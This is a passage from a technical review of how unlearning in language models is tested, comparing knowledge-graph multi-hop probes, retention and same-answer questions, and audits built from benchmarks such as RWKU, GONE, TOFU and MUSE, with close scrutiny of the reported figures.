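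Their effectiveness score has the same name as that of Wei and colleagues but measures something else. No judge scores the target from 0 to 5. For each supporting route, the score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the route's weakest fact, or 1 if the model gets any fact on the route wrong. The final figure averages over routes and then over targets. These are the results for gradient ascent on all the weights:

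| Model | Facts to forget | Number of facts | Effectiveness on routes | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | targets only | 100 | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen | targets and cut | 236 | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Qwen | targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Gemma | targets only | 100 | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma | targets and cut | 232 | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
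| Gemma | targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Removing every supporting fact ruined Gemma but gave it a perfect effectiveness score, because every route counts as broken when a model answers everything wrongly. Removing only the facts in the cut avoided this collapse and scored higher than unlearning the targets alone, with all five unlearning methods on both models.

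Unlearning the supporting facts along with the targets had different side effects on Qwen and Gemma. With all five methods, the share of Qwen's answers about neighbouring facts that stayed unchanged was 6 to 14 points lower than after unlearning the targets alone. On Gemma, this share rose slightly with three methods and fell by 3 and 8 points with the other two. Gemma mainly lost reasoning ability. Its score on the reasoning test, 0.814 before any unlearning, was lower with every method when the supporting facts were unlearned too than when only the targets were, and in the worst case it fell from 0.744 to 0.590.

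In Qwen's first row, forgetting only the targets gave a surprising score of 0.799 on the supporting routes, although the training didn't aim at those routes. One likely reason is the choice of targets. Facts with many supporting routes probably cluster around a few families and friendships, so one target may lie on a route to another. Ordinary damage to nearby facts would add to the effect.

Because the cut more than doubles the number of facts to forget, Wang and colleagues also ran a control that enlarged the targets-only set to 236 examples. Gradient ascent on Qwen then scored 0.871, against 0.926 with the cut, so over half of the gain from 0.799 came from training on more material. The enlarged set also left 0.857 of the neighbouring answers unchanged, compared with 0.745 for the cut. Across the five methods on Qwen, choosing facts with the cut kept a mostly modest advantage of 0.033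 to 0.167, but always damaged some neighbouring knowledge.

The method also becomes less effective as the number of targets grows. Averaged over the five unlearning methods on Qwen, effectiveness was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. The researchers suggest this is because the search found fewer of the routes to the additional targets. Even among the 100 main targets, it found no usable route to 4 per cent on Qwen and 7 per cent on Gemma, although the graph from the books contained routes to all of them.

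## Questions built from what the model knew before unlearning

Wang and colleagues prompted the original model for the facts around each target instead of looking them up in a public knowledge base. Shah and colleagues had already built a complete test on that idea, which they presented in 2025 at COLM, a conference on language models, and posted online in March 2026. Before unlearning, their program asks the model about a person and turns the answers into a graph. It then writes questions from the graph and asks the model those questions after unlearning. Because the graph is built from the model's own answers, it could in principle cover someone like Ada Venn, who isn't in an encyclopedia.

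Shah and colleagues also set a larger target than the earlier tests did, because they want the model to forget a whole person. For Stephen King, that includes who wrote *The Shining* and whom King married.

### Growing a graph from one name

The program starts from one name, the seed entity, and works outwards:

1. It has a language model write questions about the entity that cover ten aspects, among them a basic introduction, related people, lesser-known facts and controversies. The model under test answers them.
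2. A language model breaks the answers into triples, such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). Where a fact makes sense in both directions, it writes a triple for each.
3. The program asks whether a new name means the same as one already in the graph, as "Stephen Edwin King" and "Stephen King" do. If the model confirms this, the program merges the two.
4. The model under test rates how relevant each triple is to the seed entity, from 0 to 10. The program uses the ratings to drop generic entries such as "books".
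5. The program repeats these steps from the entities it has just found. It works breadth first, which means that it finishes everything one link from the seed before it goes two links out.

If each entity led to 50 more, the third round alone would add 125,000. The program therefore shrinks each round by a decay factor α. If the first round finds b entities, the second may add bα and the third bα², so the total after n rounds is:

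b × (1 − αⁿ) / (1 − α)

Shah and colleagues set α to 0.8 and report an average of 57.6 entities after the first round for the famous people in RWKU, an older unlearning benchmark. The formula then gives:

- depth 1: 57.6
- depth 2: 57.6 × (1 + 0.8) = 57.6 × 1.8 = 103.7
- depth 3: 57.6 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 57.6 × 2.44 = 140.5

However many rounds the program runs, the total stays below 57.6 / 0.2 = 288.

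Shah and colleagues describe all three averages as observed, but those for depths 2 and 3 (103.7 and 140.5) exactly match the formula. Averages from real graphs should differ from it, since merging and filtering remove a different number of entities for each person. Either the program filled its quota every time, or only the first average was measured and the other two were calculated from the formula.

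Building the graph takes at least three calls to a model for each entity, and the total ranged from 228 to 1,942 calls per person. The developer only has to build it once, because the same graph can be used to test every unlearning method on the same model.

### From the graph to the questions

A one-hop probe starts from something linked directly to the forgotten person, as in "Who wrote *The Shining*?" For a two-hop probe, the program starts one link further away, as in "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" The answer to both is Stephen King.

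A three-hop probe with the same ending would start one link further out, perhaps by asking who wrote the book whose protagonist is married to Wendy Torrance. The example from Shah and colleagues adds the link at the other end, asking who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. The answer is Tabitha King, which the model should also forget because Stephen King's marriage is on the list, but he is now a hidden bridge entity in the middle of the chain. If many three-hop probes take this form, they differ from two-hop probes in the kind of answer as well as the number of steps.

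Alias probes use the same chain of facts but replace a name with an alias. Shah and colleagues illustrate them with an alias for the answer, "Stephen Edwin King" for "Stephen King", but in their experiment they replace intermediate entities. This is puzzling because a two-hop question should not name its intermediate entity. The alias may instead replace the name that the question starts from.

Three other kinds of probe test what the model should keep. The first asks about facts one link from the forgotten ones, such as who the protagonist of *The Shining* is. The second asks about facts two links away, such as Jack Torrance's occupation, which is writer. The third tests whether the model can still use common relations for other entities, for instance by asking who Jack Torrance's spouse is.

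The first of these facts is also a step in the two-hop probe. As with the city of Ada Venn's employer, a low two-hop score is therefore a good result only if the model scores high on neighbouring facts.

### One score from six

Shah and colleagues draw 100 probes of each kind at random and combine the six accuracies into one score. They average the accuracies at one, two and three hops, where lower is better, and separately average the three for retained facts, where higher is better. The overall score is the harmonic mean of 100 minus the first average and the second average:

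overall = 2 × (100 − F) × K / ((100 − F) + K)

F is the average accuracy on forgotten knowledge, and K is the average accuracy on retained knowledge. The best-scoring method had residual accuracies of 11.2, 18.7 and 28.1 per cent, so F is 19.3 and 100 − F is 80.7. It scored 74.2, 78.8 and 86.1 per cent on the retention probes, so K is 79.7. The formula gives 2 × 80.7 × 79.7 / 160.4 = 80.2, which matches the published score.

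A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, scores 12.5 despite near-perfect retention, and a model that answers every question wrongly scores zero.

### What twelve methods left behind

The experiment tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gradient ascent, DPO and NPO each ran in three versions: alone, with training on retained data, and with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's output on retained data. The other three were the task-vector method, a prompt telling the model that it no longer knows the person, and ULD (unlearning via logit difference). ULD trains an assistant model on the material to forget, then subtracts a multiple of the assistant's score for each possible next word from the main model's score.

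RWKU has 200 people, and each run removed 1 per cent of them, or two people at a time, because removing many at once had ruined models in earlier work. The results are averages over three runs. They therefore describe at most six people. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the methods, with the average over all twelve:

| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | One link away | Two links away | Relations | Overall |
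|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 12.5 |
| Prompt only | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 | 52.5 | 93.4 | 68.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 44.6 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 62.3 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 | 47.1 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 64.6 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 17.8 | 22.3 | 31.4 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 74.2 | 78.8 | 86.1 | 80.2 |
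| Task vector | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 87.9 | 67.8 |
| Average of twelve | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 76.5 | 70.7 |

Residual accuracy rose with every added hop for all twelve methods. The averages were similar on two other models, at 23.1, 30.3 and 37.3 on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 19.8, 27.2 and 32.7 on IBM's Granite-3.2-8B. They were also similar on Llama with the invented authors in TOFU, another older benchmark, at 20.6, 26.8 and 33.7.

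The raw averages understate how much accuracy after unlearning rises with the number of hops. Shah and colleagues say they keep only probes the model could answer before unlearning. If so, the original model should score 100 at every length, but it scores 84.1 at three hops. Dividing each average by the original model's accuracy gives the share of originally answerable questions that the model can still answer after unlearning, which is about 20 per cent at one hop, 28 at two and 40 at three.

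The prompt-only method shows why the retention columns matter. With it, the model could still answer 93.4 per cent of the relation questions but only 34.2 per cent of those one link from the target. A model told to forget Stephen King, for example, also stops answering questions about *The Shining*. The method's two-hop score of 19.2 is nearly as good as ULD's 18.7, but ULD kept 74.2 per cent of the facts one link away.

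Training on retained data or adding the KL penalty raised average retention by 15 to 21 points and average residual accuracy by at most 2.5 points. That is a good tradeoff, though the choice of retained text may explain part of the leakage. The retained text was the Wikipedia pages linked from the target's own page, and King's page presumably links to the page on *The Shining*, which names him as the author.

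Aliases raised average two-hop accuracy from 27.0 to 29.4. Every unlearning method leaked more with aliases, by 1.2 to 5.2 points, while the original model gained 0.2. With 100 probes of each kind, the average increase amounts to only two or three more correct answers.

Prompting the model to work through a two-hop question step by step, with a few worked examples, barely changed the scores. The average stayed at about 27, and no method's score shifted by more than 1.4 points.

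### Agreement with older benchmarks

To check whether the generated probes cover the facts tested by existing benchmarks, Shah and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to extract the main entity and relation from each benchmark question, then looked for the matching triple in the graph. They found matches for 10,256 of RWKU's 13,131 questions (78 per cent) and 2,636 of TOFU's 4,000 (66 per cent). A question with several right answers counted as covered if the graph contained any of them. Reaching this coverage took an average of 143 entities per person for RWKU and 36 for TOFU. The gaps are not necessarily a fault, since a graph built from the model's own knowledge would not be expected to include facts the model never knew.

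The new test also ranks the unlearning methods in much the same order as the older tests. The rank correlation for forgetting was 0.87 with RWKU and 0.79 with TOFU, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means unrelated orders. The published TOFU figure is negative only because a higher score on that benchmark means more forgetting. The correlations for retention were 0.75 with RWKU and 0.58 with TOFU.

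The levels of residual knowledge fit less well with the claim that older tests miss failures. RWKU's own questions found more residual knowledge than the new average for 11 of the 12 methods, all but the prompt-only one. Across the twelve methods, RWKU's average is 38.3, compared with 27.0 for the new questions overall and 33.9 for the three-hop questions. RWKU's average is higher even though its questions are harder for the original model, which scores only 77.3 on them. RWKU includes adversarial questions, which may explain this. A developer who ran only RWKU would not have concluded that gradient ascent had worked, since the model still scored 39.6 per cent afterwards. The graph adds control over the form of the question, which lets the tester see that accuracy rises along the chain.

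The strongest evidence that a benchmark can miss incomplete forgetting comes from MUSE-Books, in which the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the contents of a fan encyclopedia. Gradient ascent alone and NPO alone scored zero on MUSE's measures of what remained, which looks like complete removal. With two-hop probes from the graph, 20.5 per cent remained after gradient ascent and 10.9 per cent after NPO. With three-hop probes, the figures were 26.4 and 24.1 per cent.

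These scores are difficult to reconcile, however. Both models also scored zero on MUSE's measure of the ability they were supposed to keep, which suggests that unlearning had ruined them. Yet Shah and colleagues report that the gradient-ascent model answered 84.3 per cent of relation questions correctly, which a ruined model could not do. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the length of the chain, and we can't conclude that MUSE missed a failure until someone finds out how they differ.

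Shah and colleagues had to change their procedure for this case because the novels and the encyclopedia share most of their facts. Their seeds were the entities that appear in MUSE's questions about what to forget but not in its questions about what to keep, plus the ten entities the book mentions most often. They call their framework "ill-equipped" for this kind of overlap.

### Two stages inside the model

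Shah and colleagues attribute the rise in leakage to where in the model an answer forms. Llama passes its text through 32 successive layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every word. Patchscopes, a technique for interpreting these numbers, copies them from one layer into a second prompt. That prompt pairs each word with itself (cat is cat, table is table), so the model continues it by naming whatever the copied numbers encode.

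For the direct question about *The Shining*, "Stephen King" could be read from the model's middle layers. For the two-hop question that starts from Jack Torrance, the book could be read from layers 1 to 11, and King only from layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the model almost always failed the direct question, but on the two-hop question the book and then King could still be read from the layers. The proposed explanation is that unlearning disrupts the middle layers, which handle direct questions, but not the later layers, which finish the two-hop questions.

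This result comes from one example, which Shah and colleagues chose because unlearning had succeeded on the direct question and failed on the two-hop one. They describe it as qualitative and leave a quantitative analysis for others. Their design comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which ran Patchscopes on hundreds of two-hop questions per model, without any unlearning. One of those models was Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model Shah and colleagues used. Across 379 questions that it answered correctly, the bridge entity could be read with Patchscopes in 46 per cent, at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer in 74 per cent, at layer 13.5 on average.

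Those figures support the order of the two stages, but they give less support to the rest of the explanation, because layer 13.5 of 32 is near the middle, where unlearning is supposed to cause damage. Shah and colleagues' range for the second stage, layers 12 to 32, also includes the middle layers. Gradient ascent and NPO are not restricted to those layers, although their largest changes might fall there.

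Another finding gives the idea more support. Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong, copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue. For some choice of layers, this corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and on which word's activations they copied. They conclude that later layers sometimes lack a fact that earlier ones can supply. If layers differ in the facts they can supply, unlearning could weaken a fact in the layers that direct questions draw on and leave it usable in others.

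A simpler explanation is that the model links Jack Torrance to Stephen King without going through the book. Biran and colleagues check for this by also asking the model shortened questions. For "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", they try "the spouse of Imagine", and if the model still answers Yoko Ono, they discard the full question. The equivalent here would be "the author of Jack Torrance", and a model might well answer "Stephen King". Shah and colleagues report no such check, so even their main example might fail it.

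The retention scores also suggest that the models use shortcuts to answer two-hop questions. Chaining two facts requires knowing both. On average, the models kept 61.7 per cent of the facts one link away and still answered 20.1 per cent of the direct questions. If the two losses were independent, chaining would succeed about 12 per cent of the time, but the models answered 27.0 per cent of the two-hop questions. The comparison is rough because the program drew each kind of probe separately, so the two-hop questions may concern better-known facts. Asking the direct question contained in each two-hop question would remove that doubt.

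The layer explanation also doesn't fit well with the results from step-by-step prompts. A model that works in steps first writes that the book is *The Shining* and then has to say who wrote it, which is the direct question that unlearning was supposed to stop it from answering. If the two-hop answers survived because of the late layers, spelling out the steps should have lowered accuracy, but it didn't. The model may process the direct question differently when it follows a written step, in which case the wording matters and the layers might not. To separate these explanations, a researcher could take two-hop questions that pass the shortcut check, record the layer at which each answer forms, and see whether the answers that form later survive unlearning more often.

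### A test that depends on the model it tests

Letting the model supply the facts removes the need for an outside source, but it also makes the test depend on the model's own output, including its relevance ratings. Shah and colleagues say that the rating marks the links the model should lose when it forgets the seed entity, but they prompt the model only to rate how relevant a triple is. The fact that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining* is highly relevant to Stephen King, yet it is one of their examples of a fact to keep. The prompt gives the model no way to tell such facts from the ones it should forget. Benchmarks with fixed questions have a similar gap, since according to *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* none of the current datasets marks in detail where the facts to forget end and the facts to keep begin.

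The graph also changes from run to run, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) measured this variation in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, using a similar procedure that asks a model for triples directly. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each of three topics, with identical settings and randomness set to zero. The graphs were about the same size each time, but their contents varied much more. The overlap between two runs (the number of entities found by both divided by the number found by either) averaged 0.33 for ancient Babylon, 0.41 for a television comedy and 0.51 for the German stock index. An overlap of 0.33 means that two graphs of equal size share half of their entities.

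Some of that difference is spelling. "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" count as different entities, and when Giordano and Razniewski counted names with near-identical meanings as matches, between 58 and 69 per cent of the entities had a match in the other run. Spelling still matters here, because a duplicate that the merging step misses adds a false link to a chain. Giordano and Razniewski also found that combining several runs made the result much more stable. A tester could do the same, but it would take more calls.

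Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute scores, since all twelve methods are tested with probes from the same graph. But judging whether a particular person's data are gone depends on the absolute scores, and a second graph might give a different answer. Shah and colleagues do not report how much the scores change when the graph is rebuilt. Noise in the questions would add to the variation, and Qian and colleagues, who also use language models to write their questions, warn that doing so can introduce artificial shortcuts.

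The problem is worse for little-known subjects. In the Babylon runs, the overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most entries in Wikidata and 0.22 for entities not in Wikidata. Shah and colleagues concede that expert or rarely mentioned knowledge is hard to elicit. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem because their test finds leftover knowledge by eliciting it from the model, and some knowledge is hard to elicit even before unlearning.

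The model's answers about obscure subjects may also be false. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, questioned GPT-4o-mini in this recursive way until they had 101 million triples. Another language model checked samples against web search results and judged 31 per cent of the triples true, 61 per cent plausible, 1 per cent implausible and 7 per cent false. The researchers could verify that 74 per cent of the entities existed, and this share fell as the search moved away from its starting point. A test built on the model's answers counts the removal of an invented fact as forgetting, even though removing it does nothing for a person's privacy.

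If a developer used Ada Venn as the seed, the program would ask about her historical impact, the controversies around her and her influence on the future of her field. A model that had read one staff page about her might answer with generalities or make something up, but it might well reply "Ada Venn" if asked who directs the Glacier Lab. If none of the opening questions brings out that fact, the graph will not contain it, and the probes will not test for it after unlearning.

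## Neighbouring facts that should survive, and facts shared with retained text

A test of unlearning also needs questions that the model should still answer, because a model that answers nothing correctly passes every test of forgetting. These questions are harder to choose than the ones about the target. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, a July 2026 study of unlearning on real topics, describes this difficulty as an asymmetry. The facts to forget form a short list, though the tester has to find all the ways of asking about them, while the facts to keep are everything else the model knows, which nobody can list. The tester can only sample the facts to keep, so in practice only losses within that sample count as damage. If the sample contains nothing about the Glacier Lab, a method can erase the lab along with Ada Venn's employer without lowering its score.

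A graph shows which facts lie near the target and how they connect to it. Shah and colleagues used this to ask about facts one and two links away. But the graph alone doesn't determine which nearby facts a model should keep, and researchers have made very different choices about this.

### Neighbours from a Wikipedia page

The 200 famous people in the main experiment by Shah and colleagues come from an older benchmark, *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024). Jin and colleagues started from a public ranking of fame and chose the people whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. The task is to make a model forget everything about a person, given only the model, the person's name and a brief description. The model first writes text about the person, and the unlearning method trains on that text. Jin and colleagues don't supply the original documents because reusing private text could leak it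 again, and because nobody can find every document from which a model learned about a celebrity.

GPT-4 wrote the questions from the person's Wikipedia page. Jin and colleagues kept the ones that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and then checked them by hand. There are 13,131 probes about the 200 people: 3,268 sentences with a gap to fill, 2,879 ordinary questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts in nine styles, such as asking the model to play a role. One of the nine styles is the reversed question, but the benchmark results that Dahal and colleagues reprint include only one score for all the adversarial prompts.

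To build the neighbour probes, Jin and colleagues followed the links on each person's Wikipedia page. They filtered the linked entities by popularity and used GPT-4 to help select those closely related to the person but not wholly part of the person's story. This gave 11,379 neighbour probes, nearly as many as there are probes about the people. Yang and colleagues cite one of the neighbour probes for Stephen King, the question of who plays Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*. The score for both sets of probes is ROUGE-L recall.

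In the reprinted results, gradient ascent lowered the score on the people from 79.6 to 61.3 and the score on the neighbours from 90.7 to 85.3. The drop also depended on the form of the question. For the same people, the score fell from 85.9 to 67.0 on fill-in-the-blank sentences and from 76.4 to 53.2 on ordinary questions, so the difference between the two forms grew from 9.5 to 13.8 points.

A link between two Wikipedia pages shows that their subjects are related, but not how. That makes it hard to tell whether a neighbour question depends on the forgotten knowledge. If Ada Venn had a page that linked to the Glacier Lab, a natural question would be who directs the lab, and the answer would be Ada Venn. Jin and colleagues rely on GPT-4's judgement to avoid such questions, but with labelled links a tester can apply a rule instead.

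### Questions that share only an answer

Yang and colleagues use such a rule in their benchmark, which they published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They also started from 200 famous people, but took the facts from Wikidata, using 19 hand-picked relations. GPT-4o mini turned each triple into questions. The benchmark has 664 basic questions and, for these, 1,992 paraphrases, 1,714 two-hop questions and 4,671 "same-answer" questions.

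A same-answer question has a different subject from the target fact but the same object. If the target is Khloé Kardashian's birthplace, Los Angeles, one such question is "Where was the singer Jamie Grace born?", because she was also born there. The model must still answer this question, since it should fail only on questions that need a forgotten triple. For Ada Venn, the equivalent question would be where one of her colleagues works.

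Such questions detect when a method has passed the test only by making the model less likely to say "Los Angeles" whatever the question. The model can then fail the direct question without having lost the link between Kardashian and the city. Yang and colleagues call this shortcut unlearning. Testers could easily miss it if they asked only about the target, where the result looks perfect, and a check of general knowledge may show nothing wrong either.

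Their comparison with other benchmarks lists 8,377 forget probes, but 4,671 of these are same-answer questions, which the model should still answer. The other 3,706 are the paraphrases and two-hop questions.

In the main experiment, each method had to remove 5 per cent of the basic facts, or 33 facts. The test gave three options per question, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. These are the results on Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, averaged over three runs:

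| Method | Facts to forget | Other facts about famous people | Same-answer questions | Multi-hop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.9 | 89.9 | 86.6 | 48.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.3 | 40.5 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 45.5 | 83.8 | 68.5 | 50.7 |
| KLUE | 40.4 | 89.8 | 81.5 | 60.5 |

Gradient ascent alone reduced the model to guessing on the same-answer questions. Adding retained data limited the loss on the other facts to 6 points, but the loss on the same-answer questions was still 18. This 12-point difference is the best evidence of a shortcut, because it separates damage to one answer from damage to the model as a whole. On Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 9B, every method lost between 5 and 20 points more on the same-answer questions than on the other facts. On the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the difference was at most 7 points, and one method showed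 none.

The multi-hop score needs more care. It is the average of 100 − a and b, where a is the accuracy on two-hop questions that pass through a forgotten fact and b is the accuracy on two-hop questions that pass through a fact to keep. A model that does equally well on both scores 50, whether it answers all of them or none. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between them:

b − a = 2 × score − 100

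After gradient ascent with retained data, the model scored only 1.4 points lower on the chains it should have lost than on those it should have kept. KLUE, the method Yang and colleagues propose, produces a gap of 21 points, which is better but still far from full separation.

KLUE tries to avoid the shortcut by updating only the highest-scoring 5 per cent of the model's neurons. To score a neuron, it estimates how much the neuron contributes to the right answer for the target question, then subtracts its average contribution to that same answer after unrelated questions. A neuron therefore scores high if it contributes to "Los Angeles" mainly when the question is about Kardashian, and low if it does so whatever the question.

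The comparison favours methods that forgot less, since they will also have done less damage. Yang and colleagues planned to stop each run when accuracy on the target facts fell to 33 per cent, but in the table KLUE is still at 40.4 per cent and gradient ascent with retained data is at 45.5 per cent.

### Facts chosen to be far away

Dahal and colleagues keep only facts whose objects are far from the target's object, whereas same-answer questions are right beside the target in the graph.

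Dahal and Xiong had outlined a test like this earlier, in *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?*, presented at a workshop of the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They proposed building it from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a graph of commonsense relations such as what an object is used for. In the abstract, they mention early evidence that current methods struggle with facts of this kind, but they give no figures. The full benchmark, GONE, keeps both sources but uses Wikidata for the multi-hop questions, because a commonsense relation often has several right answers and a chain of such relations soon becomes ambiguous.

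The program applies three filters when it picks a retained fact. The fact's relation must come from a different family than the target's, so if the target is an award, the sample can include the scientist's birthplace but not another fact about awards. The objects of the two facts must not share a direct link, and a search up to three links deep in the graph must find no path between them. The program also excludes citizenship, capitals and official languages, because the multi-hop questions use these relations.

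The Wikidata and ConceptNet facts produced 1,614 probes about knowledge to forget but only 252 about knowledge to keep, counting both ordinary questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences.

Dahal and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, NEDS. For each target, it finds up to ten facts about related entities, called anchors, and trains the model on them in the ordinary way while applying NPO to the target. The anchors are separate from the retained facts in the test. In the results below, forgetting is 1 minus the ROUGE-L score, so 1 means that nothing in the model's answer matched the reference, and retention is the ROUGE-L score on the retained facts.

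| Method | Llama: direct forgetting | Llama: multi-hop forgetting | Llama: retention | Mistral: direct forgetting | Mistral: multi-hop forgetting | Mistral: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.728 | 0.253 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.155 | 0.746 | 0.985 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.406 | 0.938 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Prompt telling the model to refuse | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.273 | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.606 |
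| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

Several of the numbers behind NEDS's apparently excellent results here are hard to trust. Retention often rose after unlearning, for example from 0.653 to 0.834 after gradient ascent on Mistral, even though gradient ascent does nothing to protect knowledge. The original models also scored only about 0.7 on retained questions they were supposed to know. ROUGE-L depends on wording, so some of the changes may come from how the models phrase their answers.

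A separate measurement on Llama adds to the doubt. Dahal and colleagues measured the average probability the model gave to the pieces of the correct answer. After NEDS, this fell from 0.943 to 0.786 on the target facts and from 0.916 to 0.852 on the retained ones. An average of 0.786 seems high for a model whose written answers never matched the reference. The model may have become unlikely to begin a name but still be almost certain to finish it once given the first piece. Gradient ascent is meant to lower this probability, but the average rose to 0.995 on the target facts, which points to an error in the experiment or the table.

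To see how much the choice of anchors matters, Dahal and colleagues replaced some of them with random entities more than five links away. With 80 per cent of the anchors replaced, retention was 0.894, compared with 0.882 for the proper anchors. They present this as robustness to bad neighbours. It could equally mean that the retained questions lie too far from the target to register whether anyone protected its neighbours. (This experiment also gives NEDS a direct forgetting score of 0.062, where the main results give 1.000, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

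The same method did much worse on the closer neighbours in RWKU. It lowered the score on the people to forget from 79.6 to 50.9, the best result of any method listed, but it lowered the score on their neighbours even more, from 90.7 to 57.7. Gradient ascent, NPO and the other two methods in that comparison all kept the neighbours' score above 81.

Dahal and colleagues attribute the damage to RWKU, which they say has no clear boundary around the person to forget, so that some neighbours are entangled with the target. Their set-up may also be a cause, because they built the retained training data for this run only from RWKU's tests of general ability, reasoning, truthfulness, factuality and fluency. If NEDS had no facts about neighbours to train on, it lost the part of its design meant to protect them. Either way, a developer who read only the GONE results would expect much less damage to neighbours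 than the RWKU results show.

Distance in a graph is also only a rough guide to distance inside the model. Dahal and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of retained and target questions. After NEDS, the quarter of retained questions most similar to the targets averaged an answer probability of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the least similar quarter. Both groups had passed the same graph filters.

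*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* uses 16 tiers instead of a single division between near and far facts. One of its topics is the Challenger disaster, the loss of an American space shuttle in 1986. The closest tier covers other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover similar shuttles and accidents, then more distant topics. Separate questions test whether the model now avoids a word or phrasing that appears in the questions it should forget. One is about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific. Another is about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, because a question to forget is about how many seconds into the flight the shuttle broke apart.

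The researchers first unlearned the disaster using training data from an older benchmark that doesn't grade its retained questions this way. The original model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered 44 per cent of the closest tier correctly. After unlearning, it scored zero with four of the six methods and 12 and 16 per cent with the other two. With five of the methods, it still scored 84 to 88 per cent on general knowledge, compared with 86 before. Testing only one of these tiers would have shown either almost no damage or near-total loss.

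Training on retained questions that follow the tiers made most of the methods more precise. For gradient ascent combined with retained data, the average score on everything the model should keep rose from 23.8 to 45.2, compared with 51.1 for the original model, and the share of target facts that some question could still elicit fell from 16 to 4 per cent. For NPO, that share fell from 96 to 12 per cent, but retention did not improve. One method that scrambles the model's internal activations improved little on either measure, and every target fact could still be elicited.

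### Facts that appear in both texts

The benchmarks so far ask a model to forget a person, a topic or a triple. When a copyright request asks it to forget a text, the retained text may state some of the same facts. The Harry Potter task in MUSE is an extreme case, because the model must forget the novels but keep a fan encyclopedia about them. If it still names Harry's school after unlearning, it may have learned the name from the encyclopedia.

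Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, deal with this overlap by building two graphs. Their system, LUCID, has three steps:

1. A program extracts triples from the text to forget and, separately, from the text to keep.
2. It deletes from the first graph every triple that also appears in the second, with the same subject, relation and object.
3. A language model writes questions about each remaining triple, using both the triple and the passage it came from.

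The first version of the paper, *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* (2025), called the system HANKER and reported the same question counts. Unlike RWKU, this procedure doesn't require famous subjects, so a tester could run it on the pages of a university website that mention Ada Venn.

| MUSE collection | Facts in the text to forget | After deleting shared facts | Audit questions |
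|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 24,763 | 16,912 | 69,609 |
| Harry Potter books | 41,123 | 27,254 | 111,855 |

About a third of the facts in each text to forget also appeared in the retained text. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the 100 questions in the original MUSE audit cover 7.1 per cent of the facts in the books and 0.8 per cent of those in the news, counting a fact as covered if a question mentions both of its entities. The book questions cover 2,922 facts, of which only 473 remain after removing those shared with the retained text. By that count, 84 per cent of the facts that MUSE tested on the books were ones the model was allowed to keep.

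The 84 per cent figure is probably too high. A question about something Harry and Ron did together counts as touching every triple that links Harry and Ron, and an encyclopedia is bound to contain some of those. Facts about main characters are the most likely to disappear from the list, and MUSE's questions also favour main characters.

With so many more questions, Jiang and colleagues found thousands of cases of remaining knowledge where MUSE had found dozens. They describe this as an improvement of up to three orders of magnitude, but they also asked roughly 700 times as many questions on the news and 1,100 times as many on the books, so a larger count was guaranteed. It is more informative to compare each unlearned model with the model before unlearning. These are the numbers of book questions to which the model's answer contained the whole reference answer:

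| Model | MUSE questions | Share left | LUCID questions | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 25 | | 4,729 | |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 6 | 24% | 3,490 | 74% |
| NPO with KL penalty | 4 | 16% | 3,447 | 73% |
| NPO with retained data | 0 | 0% | 1,435 | 30% |
| Task vector | 25 | 100% | 4,700 | 99% |

The first two methods removed at least three-quarters of what the model knew when measured with MUSE's questions, but about a quarter when measured with LUCID's. This gap is a much stronger reason to distrust the older audit than the raw totals. The pattern on the news articles is similar but weaker, with gradient ascent leaving 55 per cent of that knowledge by MUSE's questions and 79 per cent by LUCID's.

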